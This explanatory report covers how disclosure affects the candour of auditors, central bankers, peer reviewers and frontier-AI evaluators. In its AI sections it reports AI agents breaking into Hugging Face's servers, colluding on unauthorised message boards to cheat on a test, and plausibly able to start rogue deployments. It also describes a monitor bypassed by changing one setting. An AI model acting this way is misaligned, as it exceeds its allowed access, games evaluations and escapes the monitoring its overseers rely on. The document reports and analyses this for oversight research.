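It is also unclear whether anyone in the market used the names of American audit partners. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024), early research found no significant market reaction when firms filed Form AP. The company and the accounting firm, not investors, choose the partner, and both already knew who it was.

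Investors learn little at first from an audit partner's name, because most audit reports are clean. A clean report can follow a sound audit or one in which the partner let a problem pass. In Bourjade and Jullien's model, publishing an expert's name with only the final decision restrains him less than also publishing whether he found anything. Evidence of a bad audit also takes time to appear. In Cunningham and colleagues' sample, companies that restated their accounts announced the restatement on average 786 days after the start of the misstated period. A study of the first year after partners are named can therefore measure only how they respond to the prospect of later exposure.

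Publishing audit partners' names can also change who does an audit. In *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, Deng, Kim and Ye model an accounting firm that worries about other employers noticing its best partners. Once names are public, the firm may assign these partners to clients in a way that hides their talent, even if audits get worse. Audit quality could then stay the same or fall even though each partner had become more candid, and a study of companies' accounts would not detect the added candor.

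### Releasing what committee members said

Audit rules made names public but added nothing to what the experts reported. At the US Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, names and votes were already public, and the change concerned what members said before voting. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks all take part in the discussion, but only five of the presidents have a vote at any one time.

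Federal Reserve staff had taped the policy committee's meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes. They kept typed transcripts, but members believed that no record remained of their exact words once the minutes came out. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, revealed the transcripts in October 1993 under pressure from Congress. The Federal Reserve quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts and later committed to publishing future ones after five years. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said when they expected publication.

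Greenspan told Congress that FOMC members wouldn't share half-formed ideas if they expected them to be published, and feared that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Formal votes are of little use for testing this because they understate disagreement. In *The FOMC* (2005), Meade found that members voted against the chairman's proposal only 7.5% of the time but disagreed with him in about 30% of discussions of the short-term interest rate.

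Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used these spoken disagreements to compare 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997. Members became less likely to voice dissent once they knew that the transcripts would be published. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, found a similar drop in a longer series from 1970 to 2008. Governors disagreed with the chairman 29% of the time before members knew this, and the rate was about 10 percentage points lower afterwards, after adjusting for economic conditions. It fell by only 2 to 4 points among the regional presidents.

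The fall in disagreement fits the models of conformism and of committees that present a united front, but there are other possible explanations. The economy of the mid-1990s may have given members less to argue about, or they may have moved their arguments to private conversations, as Swank and Visser's theory predicts for committees under pressure to be open. Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. He had less chance to do this with the regional presidents, who worked in other cities, and their disagreement fell less.

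### More preparation and less debate

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, sought to separate the effect of reputation from other changes after 1993. They reasoned that newcomers have the most to prove because outsiders know least about them. Bourjade and Jullien's formula for the value of a finding implies the same, since an expert gains most when the market is unsure of his ability. If reputation matters, publicity should change newcomers' behaviour more than that of colleagues with long careers at the Federal Reserve, whereas a shift in the economy or in the style of discussion would affect both groups at the same meeting.

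The main sample covers the 19 members in office when the news came out, from four years before it to four years after. Hansen and colleagues counted words, questions and numbers in the transcripts. They also estimated how much of each speech concerned each of 40 topics, using a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together.

They analysed two parts of the meeting separately. In the first, members reported on the state of the economy, mostly from notes they had prepared over several weeks. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded, so they had less chance to prepare and a clear position to agree or disagree with.

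The table shows how much more a newcomer's behaviour changed than that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience. Each figure is a percentage of the average for all members before November 1993.

| Measure | Report on the economy | Debate on policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Time spent on data | +24% | +6% (could be chance) |
| Separate statements | −6% (could be chance) | −34% |
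| Questions asked | −3% (could be chance) | −52% |
| Similarity to colleagues' topics | −7% | +5.5% |
| Estimated probability of not dissenting | not measured | +3.5% |

In the part of the meeting they could prepare for, newcomers brought more data and raised a wider range of topics. Hansen and colleagues call this "discipline": people work harder when others can judge the result. In the policy debate, newcomers asked fewer questions, spoke less often and kept closer to their colleagues' topics. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, they found almost none of these differences, so newcomers and veterans do not seem to have been diverging before the actual change.

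The evidence on dissent is weaker than the evidence on questions. The 3.5% figure comes from a statistical estimate of how likely a member was to disagree, based on the topics he discussed. When Hansen and colleagues instead used the dissents that Meade had recorded by reading the transcripts, the difference between newcomers and veterans could have been due to chance. The result for similarity in the policy debate also depends on which of three formulas they used.

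Hansen and colleagues measured influence to weigh the extra preparation against the lost debate. They count a member as influential if others, especially other influential members, go on to discuss the topics he raises. Newcomers' influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 1.6% to 12.4% relative to veterans', depending on the formula. Hansen and colleagues conclude that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity.

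This measure can overstate newcomers' influence on Greenspan. If they started to echo his topics, and he returned to those topics six weeks later, they would appear to have influenced him even if he had learned nothing from them. A second version avoids much of this problem by comparing members' prepared reports on the economy with the policy debate later the same day. In that version, newcomers' influence on the whole committee rose by 2% to 7%, but there was only weak evidence that their influence on Greenspan rose. Neither version measures whether what the newcomers said was right.

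Most of the formal models described earlier take the expert's knowledge as given, so they cannot explain the extra preparation, but they do help explain the conformity. The five-year delay broadly follows Prat's advice not to reveal what an expert did before people can see how it turned out. But after five years, economists may still disagree about whether a different interest rate would have been better. In that case, the committee resembles the one in Visser and Swank's model, whose members hide their disagreements because outsiders never learn whether the decision was right.

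The Bank of England publishes transcripts of only part of its policy meetings. The American results give some support to this split, because most of the benefit appeared in the prepared statements and most of the harm in the debate. But members who knew that only their prepared statements would be published might move their rehearsed positions into them, and the American data can't show whether they would.

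### Did the decisions improve?

Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate whether publicity made members' recommendations more accurate, using 5,570 recommendations by 102 members at 347 meetings. In their model, the economy needs either higher or lower interest rates, and each member has an imperfect idea of which. Members also have leanings towards one answer or the other and want outsiders to think they are experts. The 1993 change affected what outsiders could see but not members' leanings, so the researchers could estimate how much members cared about their reputations by comparing the periods before and after it.

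The study finds that members hid their leanings more once the public could read the transcripts. Regional presidents usually favoured higher rates than the governors did, and this gap narrowed by about 0.06 percentage points. Over the whole sample, members were more likely to make the right recommendation with publicity than without it, though they did better in recessions and worse in booms.

In Morris's model, unbiased advisers give false reports to avoid looking biased. At the Federal Reserve, by contrast, the wish to look competent and unbiased seems mainly to have restrained people who were biased. One possible reason, based on Pavesi and Scotti's model, is that experts who also need to look competent cannot simply give whichever answer looks impartial.

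The estimate depends heavily on the model. Nobody observed which interest rate was correct at each meeting, so the researchers inferred it from the recommendations. They also reduced every recommendation to "higher" or "lower" and left out any effect on preparation, reasoning that members have large staffs to prepare them. Hansen and colleagues consider preparation the main benefit of publicity, so the two studies reach favourable conclusions for different reasons.

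Publicity also made the regional presidents respond more to conditions in their own regions. After 1993, presidents whose regions had unemployment well above the national average recommended lower rates than those whose regions were doing well. The data show no clear relationship before then. Presidents owe their appointments partly to boards of local bankers and business people, who can now read what the presidents said on the region's behalf. In the model, larger differences between regions lead to more policy errors when the discussion is public and have no effect when it is private. Publication may therefore lead an expert with two audiences to appear less biased to one while doing more to please the other.

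### Signed and published peer reviews

When a researcher submits a paper to a journal, the editor usually asks other researchers whether it deserves publication. These reviewers mostly give opinions, though the author can check some of their criticisms. Traditionally, the editor knows who the reviewers are but the author doesn't. Reviewers who sign their reports identify themselves to the author, who may later review their papers or grant applications.

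The medical journal BMJ tested greater openness in steps, using random assignment. In van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999), *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews*, editors sent each of 125 papers to two reviewers and randomly chose one to be named to the author. Two editors and the author rated the reviews without knowing which reviewer was in which group. On a scale from 1 to 5, the editors' ratings averaged 3.09 for named reviewers and 3.06 for anonymous ones. The two groups also made similar recommendations and spent about as long on their reviews. But 35% of those asked to reveal their names declined to review, compared with 23% of those who could stay anonymous.

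The BMJ then made signing its normal practice and tested whether to make the signed reviews public. *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010) reports the results. Reviewers learned only after agreeing to take part whether their review might appear on the journal's website or would go only to the author. The trial covered 471 papers submitted in 1999 and 2000.

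| Outcome | Might appear online | Author only |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews in the trial | 225 | 246 |
| Average time spent | 182 minutes | 157 minutes |
| Recommended accepting the paper | 62% | 57% |
| Papers the journal accepted | 22% | 27% |

Editors' ratings of the two groups differed by only 0.04 points, and the confidence interval excludes the 0.4-point difference that the journal considered important. The differences in recommendations and acceptances could easily be due to chance. The extra 25 minutes of reviewing time was probably not due to chance, but it did not improve the ratings, and reviewers may have spent it on wording.

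The trial probably understates how much publication would change the average reviewer. Everyone in it had accepted that their signed review might go online, and 568 of the 1,039 people the journal approached had declined. The people who declined may include those who would have changed their reviews most. Van Rooyen and colleagues couldn't tell how many would have declined anyway, because they had no comparison group for refusals. They also note that people are more likely to refuse a change proposed in a trial than one a journal has already adopted.

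The journal posted reviews only of papers it published, so reviewers could reduce their chance of exposure by recommending rejection. Camara and Dupuis's model of experts who avoid judgement would predict more negative reviews in the group facing publication. The trial shows no sign of this, and reviewers in that group were, if anything, slightly more favourable.

These trials measured quality better than candour. The rating form didn't score how critical a review was, so a polite and thorough review could score well even if the reviewer had left out his most serious doubt. Some evidence also suggests that candid reviewers have reason to worry. In the 2010 trial, when a reviewer had recommended rejection, authors rated the review 0.6 points lower than editors did, although the authors had not seen the recommendation. But the BMJ's confidential system for reporting harm caused by open review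 received only one report in nearly five years. Reviewers in a small specialty may be more likely to meet the authors again than reviewers in general medicine, which is a large field.

Evidence from other journals is more favourable on quality. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of the research, concludes that named reviewing has neutral to positive effects. It describes a randomised trial by Walsh and co-authors at a psychiatry journal, in which signed reviews were better than unsigned ones, more courteous and more likely to recommend publication. At journals where signing is optional, signed reviews are about 15% longer, but people who choose to sign may write longer reviews anyway.

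*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined the randomised trials. Open review raised the rated quality of reviews by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect, and cut the odds of rejection by 44%. The drop in rejections could be an improvement if anonymous reviewers were too harsh, but it could also mean that reviewers held back criticism to avoid offending authors who knew their names. Such reviewers would be like a scientist who fears retaliation from the company whose drug he has tested, and the harm would come from the author knowing who wrote the review, whether or not anybody else read it.

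### Publishing reviews without names

Some journals publish reviews but let reviewers remain anonymous. Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior in five scholarly journals*, studied a trial of this policy by the publisher Elsevier. They examined 9,220 submissions and 18,525 reviews from 2010 to 2017, before and during the trial. Publishing the reviews did not significantly affect researchers' willingness to review, what they recommended or how long they took. Only 8.1% of reviewers chose to reveal their names.

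For the other 91.9%, the report was public but outsiders couldn't tell who wrote it. It could affect the reviewer's reputation only with the editor, so the models of reputation would predict little change in reviewers' behaviour. The findings fit that prediction, but they don't show that publishing reviews with names would be equally harmless. Bravo and colleagues limit their conclusion to systems in which reviewers can protect their anonymity.

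Together with the BMJ's first trial, the study suggests that reviewers object more to revealing their names than to publishing their reports. The comparison is rough, because the journals covered different subjects, the studies were about 15 years apart, and Elsevier did not assign papers to the two policies at random. Other changes at the five journals could also have hidden an effect.

### Gujarat: truthful auditors without publicity

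Publishing an audit partner's name doesn't change the fact that companies choose and pay their auditors. In Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants, in which the researchers worked with the regulator to change how auditors were paid.

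About half of the plants kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. Independent technical staff repeated some of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched these repeat measurements.

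Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a standard. The plants cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations in response, presumably because they expected the regulator to act on the more accurate reports.

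Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the systems differed in who paid them and whether anyone would check their reports. These auditors reported more truthfully at plants under the new system, so differences in skill or character between auditors can't explain the result.

The finding fits the earlier comparison of drug trials, which turned on whether the company or the regulator commissions the trial. Auditors who are assigned at random and paid centrally lose most of what they could gain by hiding harm, whether or not their reports are disclosed to the market.

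The back-checks deal with invented evidence, which Bourjade and Jullien's model rules out. Repeated measurements let the regulator tell real readings from false ones, and made it risky for an auditor to report a made-up number.

The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show which mattered most. Auditors in the new system had a guaranteed fee, no need to please the plant and a chance of being caught misreporting. They may also have wanted to impress the regulator, which could affect their future work, so reputation may have mattered even though no wider market saw the reports. The researchers didn't test publishing auditors' names or readings without changing how the auditors were paid, so the experiment doesn't show how much difference publicity alone would have made.

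The method also needs a fact that somebody else can measure. A second inspector can sample the same chimney a few weeks later and get a similar reading if the plant hasn't changed. An editor can ask for a second review, but honest reviewers may disagree, so a mismatch would not prove that either had held something back.

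## What is published about outside evaluators of frontier AI

Nobody can repeat a test on an unreleased AI model without the developer's permission, whereas a second inspector in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again. Organisations that assess frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) therefore depend on the companies they assess for access. Some publish the terms they worked under, so outsiders can at least see who carried out an evaluation, how long it took and which questions were off limits.

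### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), some evaluations measure what a model can do, for example in hacking or biology. Others look for unwanted behaviour such as lying, or review a company's safety procedures. The results help the developer decide whether to release a model, so the developer is often both the evaluator's principal and the subject of the report. The public and governments also read the reports. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about what models can do and how well safeguards work.

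NPR quotes an estimate that only a few dozen organisations in the world do this work. METR, a nonprofit, studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists several others that tested models before release. Apollo Research looked for covert and deceptive actions, SecureBio for biological risks, and the security firm Pattern Labs for skill at attacking computer networks. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

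METR gets most of its money from donations. It refuses money from AI companies and gifts from employees of the leading ones, and it earns a little from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But AI companies let METR use their models for free. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR acknowledged that this free access and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with such staff.

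An evaluator that needs a company's goodwill could gain from a reassuring result, and one whose donors fear AI could gain from an alarming one. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials distrusted many evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development.

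Commercial firms can have more ordinary conflicts of interest. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic with employee-like access. Accenture was already promoting Anthropic's AI tools to other companies as part of a separate business relationship. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not mention the potential conflict.

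Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes philanthropic money as unpredictable and too scarce to support the field, and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund. Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The researchers in Gujarat did something similar, using a central fund to pay auditors whom the plants had not chosen. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but accepts free use of models from six companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

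### Who controls publication

Evaluators told NPR that the field has no common standard for what a report must include. The Future of Life Institute describes one arrangement in which the evaluator may publish its own report after the company reviews it and possibly redacts parts, and another in which the company summarizes the evaluator's main findings itself. Companies often mention outside results in a system card, the report they issue with a new model, but the card may give little detail about how the evaluator reached them.

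METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, and marks 12 as partnerships with the developer and three as having no company involvement. Those three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. An evaluator can test such a model without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot punish an unwelcome result by withdrawing access.

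Sometimes only the company sees the results. In the summer of 2026, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on questions that Google could not see, using hardware that also hid the model's inner workings from AVERI, and then gave Google a confidential report. MINT Research notes that the partners published the method but no safety score. They wanted to try out the method on a small, cheap model, so the score may not have mattered much, but readers cannot tell whether it was good or bad.

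Evaluators have some good reasons to withhold details. In a post that UK AISI summarises, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues that evaluators should be open about an evaluation's purpose and method but use "selective disclosure" for the details. Publishing datasets on chemical weapons, or effective ways to get around a model's safeguards, could help attackers. Publishing test questions could also spoil the test, because later models may learn the answers in training.

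In AVERI's founding paper, released in January 2026, Brundage and 47 co-authors rely less on publication. They argue that public transparency is not enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose giving auditors deep, secure access to information that stays private, and define four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. The public would learn how rigorous an audit was without seeing all the evidence behind it.

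### The May 2026 risk report

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, drew public conclusions from private evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models that February and March and gave it non-public information, for example about how they used AI agents in their own work.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It also concludes that the agents could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking for it. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible in the following months.

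The names of METR and the companies are public, as is the general kind of access, but the assessments of each company are not. According to METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies and one public report of more than 300 pages summarising its findings across them. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces the announcement in which METR explains that the companies could approve what non-public evidence the public version used.

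METR still published a conclusion under these terms that must have been unwelcome to all four companies, but the terms make it harder to compare the companies. For instance, METR reported that the companies' systems for monitoring their agents varied in quality, but its assessments of each company are in the private reports. METR lists another risk assessment exercise for August to October 2026, and argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals works better than testing each model just before its public release.

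### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR responded on 28 July by proposing independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask what "motives" drove the agents and how those motives arose from training. On 29 July METR and OpenAI agreed on the scope of METR's own investigation. According to MINT Research, that scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training.

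*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists other subjects the investigators were not to assess: OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry and planned fixes. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. The investigators still published a good deal within that scope, including that about 1,200 agents had used such a board to help one another cheat on a test and that 700 had joined the attack.

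The report names the three investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI gave them roughly 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and let them talk to staff. The report opens with a statement, which beSpacific reproduces, that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigators' conclusions except where the report notes it.

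This statement is more informative than saying nothing, because it marks where something important is missing. Readers still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

METR took no payment from OpenAI. It used about $400,000 worth of AI models at OpenAI's expense, according to an estimate quoted by a reader in a discussion of the report on LessWrong, an online forum. This was a cost of the investigation, not income for METR, but few nonprofits could easily have paid it themselves. According to an explanation from METR quoted in the same discussion, the original plan was for two days on site, and OpenAI invited the team back twice when the first data proved inadequate. The investigators could not query the model responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI had also withdrawn that model from its own researchers.

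Some readers objected to the terms. One praised the investigators' work but argued against calling the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite METR next time. Another was glad that OpenAI had allowed the investigation but thought the team was too small and the list of permitted questions too short. The redaction statement addresses part of the first reader's complaint, but not the concern about future invitations, which would apply even if OpenAI had redacted nothing.

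The public has only OpenAI's account of what happened in training, because the investigators' agreed scope did not include checking it. OpenAI wrote, in a report published the same day as METR's, that complex cheating had become more frequent during one training run and that training had then reinforced it. The investigators had not seen that report beforehand. According to MINT Research, an AI adviser to California's emergency services office called for a "third-party deep dive" into the training. In July, before the incident became public, Apollo Research had similarly proposed that outsiders examine partly trained models, the training data and the company's responses to warning signs, because evidence of deceptive behaviour might disappear before training ends.

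OpenAI is not unusually closed by the standards of the field. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists strong external testing among OpenAI's merits. The limits on this investigation are better known than those on most others, partly because OpenAI allowed the investigation and METR described the limits.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR's investigation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, quotes his account that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that it gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking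 too much to third party safety organizations". He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang wrote that she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get it removed.

OpenAI rejects the three fired researchers' account. It told NPR that all three had repeatedly violated its policies on sensitive information and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that some of it did involve that work. In an internal memo it shared with NPR, OpenAI wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" but gave no further details. METR declined to comment on the firings.

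Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. The dispute matters for evaluators because they learn a lot from staff, who know which data to ask for. The three researchers wrote that their dismissals had a chilling effect on former colleagues. If they are right, an evaluator could report everything it heard and still miss what employees were afraid to mention.

Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. On 22 October METR published another study of OpenAI's internal systems. The study took three weeks of testing, some or all of which may have come before the firings.

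### What evaluators ask for

Evaluators have tried to set their own disclosure rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a standard called AEF-1, which NPR describes as a set of minimum operating conditions. The standard includes questions about evaluation conditions and conflicts of interest. METR, SecureBio and the research nonprofit Transluce were among the first to adopt it.

On one such form, SecureBio reported that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to evaluate the Astra model before release. The standard suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four. These details help readers judge how thorough an evaluation was when it reports no alarming result. Short timelines seem to be common. A policy specialist at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside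 evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model becomes public.

On 18 September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for evaluators to work inside them, the Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies for the following:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. No AI company owns them, has other significant business with them or pays them according to what they find.
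- Evaluators may publish their methods, findings and evidence, as well as the terms of their access. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
- Companies do not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off funding.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar work, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.
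- Companies bring in several evaluators with different expertise, and let them make public where they disagree with one another or with the company's employees.

Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic, announced a few days earlier, seems to fail the condition about other business unless the two companies consider that business insignificant. The letter is not binding, and its prominent signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Brundage, mostly come from universities, evaluation groups and policy organisations. All signed in a personal capacity.

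The condition about retaliation may be the hardest to meet. A company can promise not to sue, and a common fund could keep paying an evaluator whose findings the company disliked. But the company could still choose a different evaluator for its next model without giving a reason.

### Laws and pledges

Governments have so far required little to be published about outside evaluators of frontier AI. The main rules differ in whether they call for outside evaluation and in what the public would see of it.

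| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Outside evaluation | What others see of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In use, but companies choose whether to sign | Required of signatories, with exceptions | The EU's AI Office gets available reports |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Not required | The public learns how far outsiders were involved |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Not required | Much the same as in California |
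| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits begin in January 2028 | Required every year | The public gets a summary |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Promised | The company's board gets the report |

The EU code sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to giving qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, but the code does not specify how much is adequate. A signatory does not need outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. Signatories send outside evaluators' reports to the AI Office as far as confidentiality allows, and the code provides for evaluators to keep control over publishing their findings.

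SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer can comply by stating that none were. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can and keep the full version for five years. The law also protects safety staff who report serious dangers to public authorities or to colleagues with the power to act, but it does not list outside evaluators among the people they may tell. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

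Illinois goes further by requiring developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries from 2028, according to MINT Research. These audits check compliance, so they may involve less model testing than METR or SecureBio does. The company being audited also commissions the audit, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system.

President Trump signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's company xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. Accounts of the accord mention no duty to publish the auditor's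 findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line from it saying that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

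### What happens to the findings

Companies may not act on even a candid public report. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for evidence that companies act on what outsiders find. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

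Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers searched for a specific and proportionate response to each of these, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have documented the response publicly and tied it explicitly to the finding. They found none for 154 of the 179 (86%). Governments or other policy makers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

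The 86% may include problems that companies fixed, because a company that repairs a fault quietly or without crediting the evaluator counts as not having responded. Companies may have reasons to keep repairs quiet, since announcing one draws attention to the fault. The study's conclusion is therefore about the lack of public evidence. Casper had already taken a side on how much outside oversight companies need by signing the open letter on embedded evaluators, but the criteria for significant risk were set in advance.

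The study could include only published reports. Nobody outside the companies knows how many evaluations ended in a private memorandum, or whether those memoranda contained worse findings than the published reports. The public knows about AVERI's confidential report to Google only because both parties wanted to publicise the method.

Softening is even harder to detect. A redaction statement covers what a company removed from a report, but not what evaluators left out of their first draft because they expected an objection or hoped for another invitation. Some softening may be unintentional. In August, METR relied on OpenAI's models to read the transcripts, and disclosed that one model had failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had no evidence that the model had understated the deception on purpose.

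Researchers studying the Federal Reserve could compare what members said in private with what they said once they expected publication. METR's work in May 2026 produced the nearest equivalent for AI, a private report for each of four companies and a public report on all of them. Comparing the private and public reports would show what was left out of the public one, but not what METR was unwilling to tell the companies.

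## What the models and evidence imply for AI evaluators

No study seems to have measured whether publishing AI evaluators' names and reports makes them more candid. The reputation models and field evidence described earlier concern other experts, so we can only infer how they apply to AI evaluators. Each inference holds only to the extent that an evaluator's working conditions match the model's assumptions.

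### Models written for AI auditors

A few researchers have modelled AI auditors' incentives directly, but they ask other questions. *Both eyes open* (2023) describes a market in which governments license private regulators and AI companies choose which of them to hire. The paper warns against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. It recommends paying them unless they turn out to have missed something they should have caught, which works only if somebody later discovers what they missed.

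*Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) adds the people who use AI. Its regulators, who may be government bodies or third-party auditors, either monitor companies properly or cut corners to save money. If users trust AI only when regulators do their job well, regulators have a reason to do it well. Publicity would matter because users need to know how a regulator has performed. But the model covers only regulators' effort and doesn't address whether they report bad findings.

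*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of six AI developers and an evaluator that scores their models. In one version, developers pay the evaluator for each test attempt, up to ten a round, and keep the best score. If the errors in the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten attempts beats the average by about 1.5 standard deviations, even though the model is no better. In two runs with language models playing the institutions, published scores ended up further from users' satisfaction than in matching runs without payment.

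Two runs are too few to establish an effect, and the evaluator in this simulation has no bad news to hide. Dave and colleagues say they left out evaluators' reputations and the disclosure of evaluators' conflicts of interest, among other things. The models of other experts are therefore still the better guide to candour.

### Findings and judgements

An evaluator's report usually mixes hard evidence with opinion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a good example of hard evidence, a test that anyone with the same access can repeat. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's own AI agents. The monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so changing a single setting left an agent unmonitored.

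An opinion is harder to check. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low, but another careful reader could disagree.

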